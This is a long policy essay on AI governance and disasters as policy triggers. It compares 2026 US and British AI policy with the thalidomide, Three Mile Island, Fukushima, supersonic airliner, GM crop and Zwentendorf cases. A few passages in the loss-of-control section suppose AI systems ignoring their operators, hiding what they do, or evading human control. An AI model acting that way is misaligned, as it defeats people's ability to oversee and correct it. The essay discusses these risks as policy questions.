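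Federal policy moved back towards oversight in 2026 without a change of president. Trump had planned to sign an order on frontier models in front of technology executives on May 21, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way" of the US lead over China. He signed an order on June 2 without a ceremony.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* called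 this a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach.

The new order goes further than Biden's in one respect, because it offers officials early access to the models themselves, where Biden's asked for reports. It is weaker in others, because participation is voluntary and the text rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence for new models. It also covers only hacking, while Biden's definition included models that could escape human control.

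The administration's later statements mostly rejected binding rules. In September 2026 Trump dismissed "globalist" control of AI and promised that the US would keep racing to lead (Datoc (2026), *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). A week later he ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" in official documents, and leading technology companies signed a separate accord (Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

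In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the force's task as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Policy could therefore shift again before 2029 if one faction prevails.

The administration has both loosened and tightened rules on chip exports. It drafted a rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, then withdrew it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). A narrower regulation took effect on November 19. It restored earlier licence requirements for a group of restricted countries and added five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, though most US-headquartered companies operating in those five are exempt (Morrison Foerster's *BIS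 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The new rule appeared two weeks after the midterms, when lawyers were predicting that Congress would examine the administration's chip policy closely. Officials had been working on chip rules for months, and worries about China explain the rule's content better than the election result does, though the election may have sped it up.

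### What the 2026 election can change

The new Congress convenes in January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Democrats will be at least 11 senators and 17 representatives short of the votes needed to override him, based on the November 8 seat counts in Washington Policy Review's *So, About That Election* (2026). Any law that makes AI testing mandatory, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei outlined in November, therefore needs either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

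Stopping a law is much easier than passing one. A Democratic majority in either chamber can refuse to pass a preemption bill, and state laws would then face only lawsuits and pressure over grants. Bracy notes that one new member, Manny Rutinel of Colorado, was a main author of the state AI law that Trump singled out for criticism in his December 2025 order. Rutinel could join the House committee that handles much AI legislation.

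Democrats can also use congressional investigations to make officials explain what the government learned from testing frontier models, and to question company executives in public. This could help voters notice dangers now hidden inside laboratories, though a hearing cannot force a company to change anything. Omer Tene, a privacy lawyer quoted by Bracy, expects "intense scrutiny" of the Federal Trade Commission, including its decisions not to act.

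Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a federal rule by a simple majority in each chamber, and the agency may not then issue a similar one. Because GAO treated a press release as a rule, senators could use the same argument against other quiet decisions to stop enforcing AI regulations. The president can veto the cancellation, so the procedure is most useful to a party that has just won both Congress and the White House. It can only remove rules, and Congress has no equally quick way to create them.

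The most promising route to a lasting AI law before 2029 may be the yearly defence bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. Legislators could add AI testing to it, as they did with the AI research Act in 2020, and Trump would then have to veto the whole bill to stop it. But the Republicans who overrode his veto in 2020 did so to save a defence bill, and they might not do the same for AI rules.

Democrats would first have to agree on what AI legislation to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb superintelligence and halt new data centres. Representative Scott Peters, a moderate, called the discussion "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". If Democrats can't agree by 2029, a Democratic president could sign new executive orders on the first day in office, but the next Republican president could cancel them just as quickly.

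### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, but it has not passed the bill more than two years after winning a large majority in July 2024. It had repeated the promise that month in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons should find an AI law easier to pass because it faces no presidential veto.

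The American election may have contributed to the delay of Britain's AI bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with Trump's new administration. They later considered a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it further. British voters had chosen a party that promised AI rules, but the government had other priorities, and the delay did it little political harm.

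On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, now Britain's prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to pursue this through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British bill, although a parliamentary committee asked for a bill in September. International rules would cover far more of the industry than a British law could, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. But if Burnham waits for the United States to agree, the British bill will depend on a president whom British voters cannot remove and who has already rejected international control of AI.

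## Can a disaster make governments act quickly?

Governments that have left a problem alone for years sometimes pass a law within months of a disaster. How fast they move depends heavily on whether somebody had already worked out what the law should be.

### How a policy window opens and closes

The political scientist John Kingdon set out the standard explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He borrowed an idea from research on organisations, that people often develop a solution first and look for a problem afterwards. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) quotes the original 1972 description of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer".

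Kingdon described three *streams* that run at the same time and mostly independently. In the problem stream, statistics, reports and disasters affect which complaints officials notice. In the policy stream, civil servants, academics and campaigners work out proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. California's vetoed SB 1047 is now such a proposal, because a legislator could reuse its text after an accident. The politics stream consists of election results, pressure from interest groups and officials' sense of the public mood.

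A *policy window* is a short period in which a problem, a ready solution and political will coincide, so that large changes can pass. A disaster or an election can open one. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, when sympathetic officials leave, or when people believe the government has dealt with the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention moves faster than people can draft a law, so advocates may need a solution ready before the problem becomes urgent.

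### Which disasters change policy

Kingdon called disasters that draw attention to a problem *focusing events*. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) made the idea precise enough to test. Its definition, reproduced in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), requires an event to be sudden and fairly rare. The event must cause harm, or reveal possible future harm, that is concentrated in a particular place or community. Officials and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time, which leaves officials little opportunity to prepare a reassuring account.

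Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which will matter. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill law for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in March 1989. Public anger ended the deadlock, and a new law passed in August 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island changed less, because its effects were hard to see and politicians were already divided over nuclear power.

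Attention alone is often not enough to make governments act. DeLeo and colleagues point to American school shootings, after which each side promotes its own account of the problem and Congress often passes nothing. They also cite research finding that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, and that change more often follows several similar events.

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle*, in which public attention to a problem rises and then fades. At first only experts worry about the problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and expects a quick solution, learns what a solution would cost, and gradually loses interest. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, though any programmes created earlier may continue.

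Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, examined 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Activity rose and fell in most policy areas, but where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. The whole federal government grew over those years, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, an agency that legislators create in a panic can keep working long after voters have lost interest.

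### Thalidomide, 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the American drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. Witnesses also revealed that companies were selling some drugs that did not work, which was then legal. His 1961 bill met opposition from drug companies, doctors' organisations and members of his own party.

Meanwhile, the sedative thalidomide was causing severe birth defects in other countries. *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* (2012), the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) interview with its historian John Swann, describes how the thalidomide story rescued the bill. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer's safety evidence was poor. Doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to the defects in late 1961, but American newspapers paid little attention. Kefauver's staff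 then leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which put it on the front page on July 15, 1962. President Kennedy signed the new drug law 87 days later, on October 10.

The disaster became a focusing event in the US only when the article publicised it, about eight months after the facts became available. It did so even though there were few American victims. Swann counts about 17 American babies with the characteristic limb defects, against 8,000 to 10,000 cases worldwide.

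Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law's passage to the national shock rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. But the investigation had given Congress a bill to amend. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drug policy, legislators removed most of its price provisions and emphasised safety and effectiveness. The best-known new requirement was proof that a drug works, although thalidomide had worked well as a sedative. Other provisions, such as stricter supervision of drug trials, were more relevant to the disaster, since the American manufacturer had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors in a supposed trial.

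### Three Mile Island, 1979

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. The small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979.

Congress still rejected a six-month pause in new construction permits. The Senate voted it down 57 to 34 that July, and the House followed, 254 to 135, after a presidential commission had criticised the regulator. The League of Conservation Voters, in *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979), called the House vote partly symbolic because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already stopped issuing permits on its own. Fifteen months after the accident, Congress used the regulator's funding bill to strengthen emergency planning around reactors.

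The commission did more than Congress because it already had the staff and legal powers to act. It changed its rules on operator training, control-room design and radiation protection. Its emergency-planning rules also gave state governments unexpected leverage. New York and Massachusetts later refused to help plan for accidents at two new plants, Shoreham and Seabrook. Shoreham's owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Seabrook received its licence in 1990, after the commission decided it could rely on the utility's own emergency plan.

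American reactor orders had stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates the last applications for construction permits to 1978. The accident made an industry that was already in trouble harder to revive.

### Fukushima and Germany, 2011

Germany had decided to abandon nuclear power nine years before Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a phase-out with the electricity companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. The law banned new plants and limited how much electricity each existing reactor could produce before closing, based on a working life of about 32 years. The last reactors would have closed in the early 2020s.

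In autumn 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition postponed Germany's nuclear phase-out, extending the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. Polls showed that most Germans opposed the extension. It had been in force for three months when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on March 11, 2011, and reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down.

Merkel suspended the extension on March 14. The next day her government and the states agreed to take the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. Less than two weeks later, her party lost Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for 58 years, and the Greens won the premiership of a German state for the first time. On June 30, 111 days after the earthquake, the national parliament voted to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The law took effect in August.

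Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. She also had an obvious electoral reason to act. Both motives probably mattered, and she could return to a policy that Germans already knew.

Acting this quickly caused legal problems. Courts later found that the state of Hesse had broken the law by shutting two reactors during the suspension without giving their owner a proper hearing. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016 but ruled that the companies deserved compensation for some of their losses, and the government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion. Closing the reactors took much longer than deciding to close them. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors running for a few extra months and closed them on April 15, 2023.

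France and Britain kept their nuclear programmes after the same accident. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from reactors, and both its main parties had long supported nuclear power. The French regulator ordered expensive safety improvements. François Hollande, elected president in 2012, promised to cut the nuclear share to half by 2025, but later governments postponed the target and parliament abolished it in 2023.

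Britain kept its plans for new reactors after Fukushima. Dependence on nuclear power cannot explain that decision, since reactors supplied a smaller share of electricity in Britain than in Germany. Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no reason to restrict the country's existing reactors, and in July 2011 Parliament approved a policy that named eight sites for possible new ones. Ministers wanted the new reactors to reduce carbon emissions and replace old plants. They also had less to fear from voters than German ministers did, because Britain's anti-nuclear movement was smaller and its Green Party held one seat in the House of Commons. Fukushima made politicians everywhere reconsider nuclear power, but only Germany had both an earlier phase-out law to return to and a party ready to take votes from the government if it refused.

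### What AI incidents have produced

Four recent developments in AI allow a comparison with these older cases.

| Event | Main official response | Time from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, US | New drug law | 3 months |
| Three Mile Island, US | Changes to the regulator's rules, then a modest statute | 15 months to the statute |
| Fukushima, Germany | Nuclear phase-out | Under 4 months to the vote |
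| Deaths linked to companion chatbots | State laws in New York and California | 7 and 12 months from the first prominent lawsuit |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Federal order on voluntary testing | 2 months |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Official warnings and advice | Weeks |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | Official advice to replace it sooner | Days before the companies' announcement |

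Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are the clearest case of harm leading to binding rules. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. Other families also filed lawsuits, including one against OpenAI in August 2025. In May 2025 New York used its budget to require operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California passed a similar law that October, with extra protections for children and a right for injured users to sue.

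Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, before California's law took effect. The company declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

The victims were identifiable, their grieving parents could testify, and legislators could adapt existing ideas about protecting children online. Few politicians wanted to oppose child-safety rules, and even Trump's order against state AI laws left room for them. But the chatbot laws do not require anyone to test whether a model can escape human control.

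The response to Claude Mythos Preview was faster but weaker. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. Trump's order on voluntary early access to such models followed on June 2, and its focus on hacking suggests Anthropic's warning influenced it. Nobody had suffered an attack that could increase the pressure for a binding rule, and experts disagreed about how alarming the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in exploiting software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Within a week of the order, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards.

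Actual attacks increased that autumn. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents, and the FBI warned operators of critical infrastructure. So far these agencies have mainly offered warnings and advice. The attacks are spread over many victims, and investigators often cannot be sure what AI contributed. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the British agency also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Victims can act on that advice, but it does not call for any change by AI developers.

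On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first, and the National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch sooner to newer standards. The secrecy is sensible, but it leaves voters with little information. A solution is ready, because the US published the replacement standards in 2024. If governments now set binding deadlines, they will probably apply to cryptography and not to AI development.

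### Would a gradual loss of control produce a focusing event?

A gradual loss of control may never meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event. If a company lets AI choose first its suppliers, later its staff and eventually its strategy, there may be no single day when something goes wrong. The loss of influence would be spread across society, and many of the steps would save money or improve a service.

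A visible disaster might come only after people can no longer manage without the systems that caused it. People might also blame the wrong thing. Suppose an AI system running a power grid ignored its operators and caused a blackout. Investigators who found a badly chosen setting might recommend better training for the operators. If they suspected a foreign attack, the government might give AI more authority over defence.

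DeLeo and colleagues give some reason for hope, because statistics can also put slow problems on the agenda. Human cases of bird flu accumulated slowly in the 2000s, and American officials used the time to revise their emergency plans and the liability rules for vaccines. For AI, governments could use mandatory reporting to compile a trusted count of incidents in which models evaded their operators. However, the bird flu measures prepared the country for a pandemic without making one less likely. That kind of preparation would be much less useful against an irreversible loss of control.

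Others expect smaller accidents to come first and provide a warning. The history of drug law supports this view. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Bills that had stalled in Congress then advanced, and from 1938 manufacturers had to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Kelsey used that law 22 years later to keep thalidomide off the American market.

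This argument assumes that early accidents resemble later ones. A weak AI system is likely to fail in ways its users can see, while a more capable one might conceal what it is doing. Developers who corrected only the visible failures could become more confident as the danger grew. The time between a first accident and a far worse one may also be much shorter with AI than it was with drugs.

### Rules written for the last accident

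A law that Congress writes after a disaster may prevent only a repeat of that disaster. If Congress had merely banned the poisonous solvent in 1938, Kelsey would have had no power to stop thalidomide. She could act because the law required evidence of safety for new drugs in general, including those not yet invented.

Even a general law can make regulators rely on the wrong evidence. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) describes the 1962 drug law as "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that entrenched animal testing. It argues that thalidomide does not cause birth defects when given to pregnant rats and mice, so tests on those animals could have missed the danger. In Swann's more favourable account, the same law made controlled trials in people the standard for approving drugs. Both accounts can be right, since Congress may improve one kind of evidence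 while giving another too much weight.

Nuclear regulation became more detailed after Three Mile Island. By the early 1990s, electricity companies complained that they had to follow prescribed methods even when they had already met the safety goal in another way. They had a financial interest in looser rules, but some regulators agreed. In 1995, 16 years after the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy of using risk calculations more widely, which could show where its rules were stricter than safety required.

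Existing AI rules target the kinds of harm that prompted them. New York requires chatbots to remind users that they are not human, and Trump's order provides for measuring how well models can hack. Requiring developers to show that a model is safe before release would also cover dangers that have not yet appeared. But nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a capable AI system will stay under human control, whereas chemists in 1937 could have used existing research to identify the poisonous solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide. Legislators could instead let an agency change its tests as the science improves, so it would not have to wait for another accident to persuade Congress.

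## When has public opposition stopped a technology?

Public opposition has stopped several technologies that governments or large companies wanted, sometimes without a disaster. Opposition has worked best before many people used the technology, and where a public body had to fund or license it. AI only partly meets these conditions.

### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the US to developing an airliner that would fly at more than twice the speed of sound. Britain and France were already working on Concorde, and American officials feared losing the market to them or to the Soviet Union. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the 1974 book *Advice and Dissent* by the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, recounts how the government spent nearly $1 billion on the project before Congress ended it.

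The main nuisance was the sonic boom, which people hear in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) subjected Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, and residents filed more than 15,000 complaints. At the end, 73% of those polled thought they could learn to tolerate such booms. The FAA kept planning for flights over land. Boeing's design later grew to more than twice the weight Kennedy had specified, and the expected boom became louder.

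Suisman's *The Great Boomdoggle* traces the early opposition largely to Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aeronautics expert. Organised American opposition began in March 1967, when the physicist William Shurcliff and a Harvard biologist founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in his spare time, and it grew to about 4,000 members.

President Nixon commissioned two reviews of the aircraft programme in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended ending it. Nixon continued the programme, saying he wanted the US to keep leading the world in air transport. Documents from one review became public that year, yet Congress still approved the money by a wide margin. About six months later, the House approved funding by only 176 to 172. The case against the aircraft had hardly changed, but the environment had become a national issue and an election was coming. An aide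 to the project's main Senate supporter said afterwards that trading votes and pressuring colleagues stops working once the whole country is watching.

In March 1971, the House voted 215 to 204 and the Senate 51 to 46 to end funding for the SST, the Harvard Crimson reported in *Senate Defeats SST*. An attempt to revive the project failed in May, when senators voted 58 to 37 to remove $85.3 million for it, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

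Opponents deserve only part of the credit. Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the airliner's poor economics was decisive. If the airliner had promised large profits, Boeing might have found private investors. The campaign made Congress look closely at a project with poor economics, which is easier than stopping one that is likely to make money.

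### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European activists questioned the safety of genetically modified (GM) crops from the 1980s, but most people had barely heard of the crops. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 study of the GM protests by a researcher who had also joined AI protests, dates the change in public attitudes to 1996 and 1997. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, during the crisis over mad cow disease. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, the following February. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly involved GM food, and nobody had shown that GM food had made anyone ill. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition still rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. British officials had wrongly assured people that beef was safe, which probably made assurances about GM food less convincing.

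Several governments banned GM crops in 1997, including crops that the EU had approved. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products in 1998 and 1999. The EU approved no new GM crop after October 1998, and in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block further approvals. This *de facto* moratorium was possible without a law because each crop needed a licence and enough governments refused to grant one.

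In 2003 the US, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization about the EU's moratorium on approving GM crops. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, but it did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. By then the EU had adopted strict rules on labelling and tracing and started approving crops again. A 2015 law let member states ban the cultivation of crops the EU had approved, and more than half did so. The trade complaint therefore changed very little on European farms, which grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares in 2018, against more than 70 million in the US. Europeans rejected growing GM crops much more thoroughly than using them, since Europe kept importing GM soya to feed its animals.

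The EU is loosening its rules for gene-edited plants, which a 2018 court ruling had placed under GM law. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that the European Parliament approved the change in June and that campaign groups call it backdoor deregulation. Plants that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GM requirements. The new rules will apply two years after they enter into force, and countries may still ban cultivation of the more heavily altered plants, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

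### Austria's unused nuclear plant

Austria finished a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, and never switched it on. The best argument for opening it was that the money had already been spent. Protests had begun in 1972, according to ECRP's *Austrian referendum on nuclear power*, and local groups formed a national organisation in 1975. The conservative People's Party withdrew its support for the plant in 1977. PLAGE, an anti-nuclear group, says the plant had all its permits when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided in June 1978 to hold a referendum.

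On November 5, 1978, Austrians rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,308 votes to 1,576,839, or 50.47% to 49.53%, according to *The Year 1978*. If 15,000 opponents had voted the other way, it would have opened. Some opponents may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky rather than nuclear power, because he had hinted that he would resign if he lost. He stayed in office and won the next election easily.

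Parliament banned nuclear power that December. But Kreisky and the next government kept looking for a way to open the plant until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, according to the House of Austrian History. The ban is now part of the constitution. *After the Referendum* puts the plant's total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion.

| Technology | Stage when opponents stopped it | Who acted | Time from first protests to halt | Did the halt last? |
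|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | Design and early construction of prototypes | Congress | 4 years from the first organised group | Yes for the project; the FAA now wants to end the related flight ban |
| GM crops in Europe | On sale, but hardly grown in Europe | National governments and the EU | More than 10 years, but only 2 or 3 once opposition spread | Largely for cultivation; gene-edited plants will face looser rules |
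| Zwentendorf | Finished and licensed | Voters, then parliament | 6 years | Yes |

### Where opposition failed

These cases are famous partly because the opponents won. Nobody has a full list of the campaigns that failed, so the three successes cannot show how often opposition works.

The same GM crops fared very differently in the United States than in Europe. US regulators approved them under existing laws, and farmers began planting them widely in 1996. By 2000, more than half of soybean land was planted with GM varieties, mostly for animal feed and for oils in processed food, where shoppers would not notice them. Opponents then focused on labelling. Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, but Congress overrode it with a weaker national rule in July 2016, the month Vermont's law took effect.

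American opponents of GM crops got some help from abroad. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved its GM wheat, largely because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse it. Foreign customers could influence AI companies in the same way if enough of them rejected a product.

Opposition to social media came later still. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and had a billion users by 2012, several years before the main scandals over privacy and elections. By then, people who left would lose touch with friends or customers who stayed. Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms in December 2025, and other governments have shown interest in similar limits. These rules change who can use social media, but hardly any politician proposes abolishing it.

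Concorde is a closer comparison with the American airliner, since people objected to the same noise. Shurcliff's league supplied about a third of the money for the British campaign against it. The campaign failed to stop Concorde's development, partly because a treaty between Britain and France made it expensive for either to withdraw. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only the two countries' own airlines operated it. Opponents still limited its use, since bans on supersonic flight over land left it few useful routes.

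### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Opponents won most easily when the technology would stop if officials did nothing. Congress had to vote money for the supersonic airliner every year, and European farmers could not plant a GM crop until the EU licensed it. AI development continues if officials do nothing, because private investors pay for most of it and no US law requires a licence to train a model. Opponents of AI training therefore need both chambers of Congress and probably the president's signature, while opponents of the airliner needed a majority in only one chamber. Data centres are the main exception because they need permits.

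**Large, visible sites** also help opponents. Zwentendorf was a single building. GM fields were scattered, but a few supermarket chains controlled much of what Europeans ate. The most powerful AI models need enormous data centres, which are easy to find. But *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, warns that a data centre training an AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Neighbours can block construction of a data centre, but enforcing a rule about training requires access to the computers inside.

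**Substitutes** make it easier to halt a technology. Travellers could use ordinary jets, and European shoppers could buy ordinary food. Austria had plenty of hydropower and later built a coal-burning power station near Zwentendorf. As *Go Mobilize* points out, people could keep using today's AI models if governments stopped companies from training more capable ones, so this condition favours opponents more than it first appears. A company would still resist if its rivals could go on improving their models, so the rule would have to apply to every company.

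**Daily use** of a technology gives people more to lose from a halt. Few people had anything to lose from the three halts, because the airliner and the nuclear plant had no customers and GM food offered shoppers slightly lower prices at best. AI was different by 2023, when *Go Mobilize* reported that more than a quarter of the public used it every day. Several people at a London protest in early 2026 told Transformer that AI was mostly good for frivolous things such as making memes. Programmers and companies that have rebuilt their work around AI would disagree, and would lobby against a halt.

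**Weak military and trade rivalry** is the condition that AI meets least well. Kennedy and Nixon both defended the supersonic airliner as a way to stay ahead of other countries. That argument lost force partly because a government panel doubted Concorde would succeed and the armed forces already had supersonic technology. Officials who worry about Chinese AI can point to a more capable rival, and their own armed forces want AI too. The airliner case suggests voters can reject a race when the rival looks weak. If China also limited its most powerful models, the American argument for racing would be weaker.

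The EU's approval process also helped Europe's opponents. *Go Mobilize* argues that strict countries could hold up approvals for the whole EU, and that companies then supported common European rules to escape a patchwork of national ones. The common rules turned out to be strict. American AI companies also want one set of national rules, but AI needs no federal approval that a state like California could hold up, and Congress can preempt strict state laws, as it did with Vermont's labeling law.

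### Which parts of AI could voters stop?

| What opponents want to stop | Who could stop it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre | Councils, state governments, utility regulators | Existing data centres and new ones elsewhere |
| Training of more capable models | Congress, or several governments together | Current models and cheap ways to improve them |
| A chatbot or other online service | The company, or a government that restricts it | Rival services |
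| A model whose weights are public | Nobody, once enough people have copies | The copies |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A government can ban businesses from selling a service based on public weights, but it cannot find and delete every copy. Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote several of AI Impacts' case studies, argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, because others can copy a design once it exists. Voters who want to keep dangerous models from becoming public therefore have to act before a developer releases them, and preferably before it trains them.

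Local bans on data centres work earlier in the process and can slow the whole industry, but they apply regardless of what the computers are for. A town that refuses a new data centre may block servers for a search engine while a company trains a more dangerous model in an existing one.

Restrictions on the use of nuclear power also slowed its development. AI Impacts explains that new technologies usually get cheaper as companies build more of them, so countries that stopped building reactors also stopped learning how to build them cheaply. The group is unsure how far this applies to AI, because a developer may be able to make a model more capable without releasing it. Companies could also use an unreleased model for their own research. A ban on public use might leave the most advanced systems inside laboratories, where voters would know less about them.

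### The argument over precedents

Researchers who worry about AI disagree about how much these histories prove. Katja Grace helped start the argument with *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published in December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She disputes the belief that slowing a valuable technology would be radical or unheard of, with examples that include nuclear energy, human cloning, GM food and medical research. US regulators, for instance, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace infers that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think. She also complains that her colleagues treat any delay short of a permanent halt as worthless.

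AI Impacts, which Grace co-founded, then looked for *resisted technological temptations*. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group studied three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering (intentionally cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It found that regulators often err on the side of refusal, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023), includes GM crops only as a plausible case that the group had not investigated.

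Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the weapons that countries built better than the plans that were abandoned. For example, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or started ended without a bomb. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, many of which still need proper study.

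Technical shortcomings may explain some of those cases. *Paths Untaken* attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. If a technology was not good enough, its failure is poor evidence that people can give up something they want. This also somewhat weakens the American airliner as a precedent.

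Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, objected more broadly in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computing, almost always spread in the end, and that AI belongs with them rather than with airliners. This is a good reason to doubt that a worldwide halt could be permanent, but it is less persuasive against a delay of five or ten years, which could be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control more capable systems.

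Grace also reports objections to delay itself. The writer Scott Alexander raised the worry that a campaign for caution would mostly slow the US and its more careful companies, letting reckless developers elsewhere finish first. Others think that slowing AI now could cause a faster and more dangerous jump later, for instance if companies kept accumulating chips during a pause in training. A limit on data centres would reduce the second risk, because it would also restrict the chips.

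AI Impacts is cautious about applying its own precedents to AI. Its biggest doubt is whether anyone had a strong incentive to pursue the technologies that were held back. Cheap, clean electricity benefits society as a whole, but a power company cannot collect most of that benefit, whereas AI companies expect to profit directly. The risk from AI may also depend less on how much is built. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. But if a single AI system could escape human control and threaten the world, regulation as successful as nuclear regulation would still not be enough.

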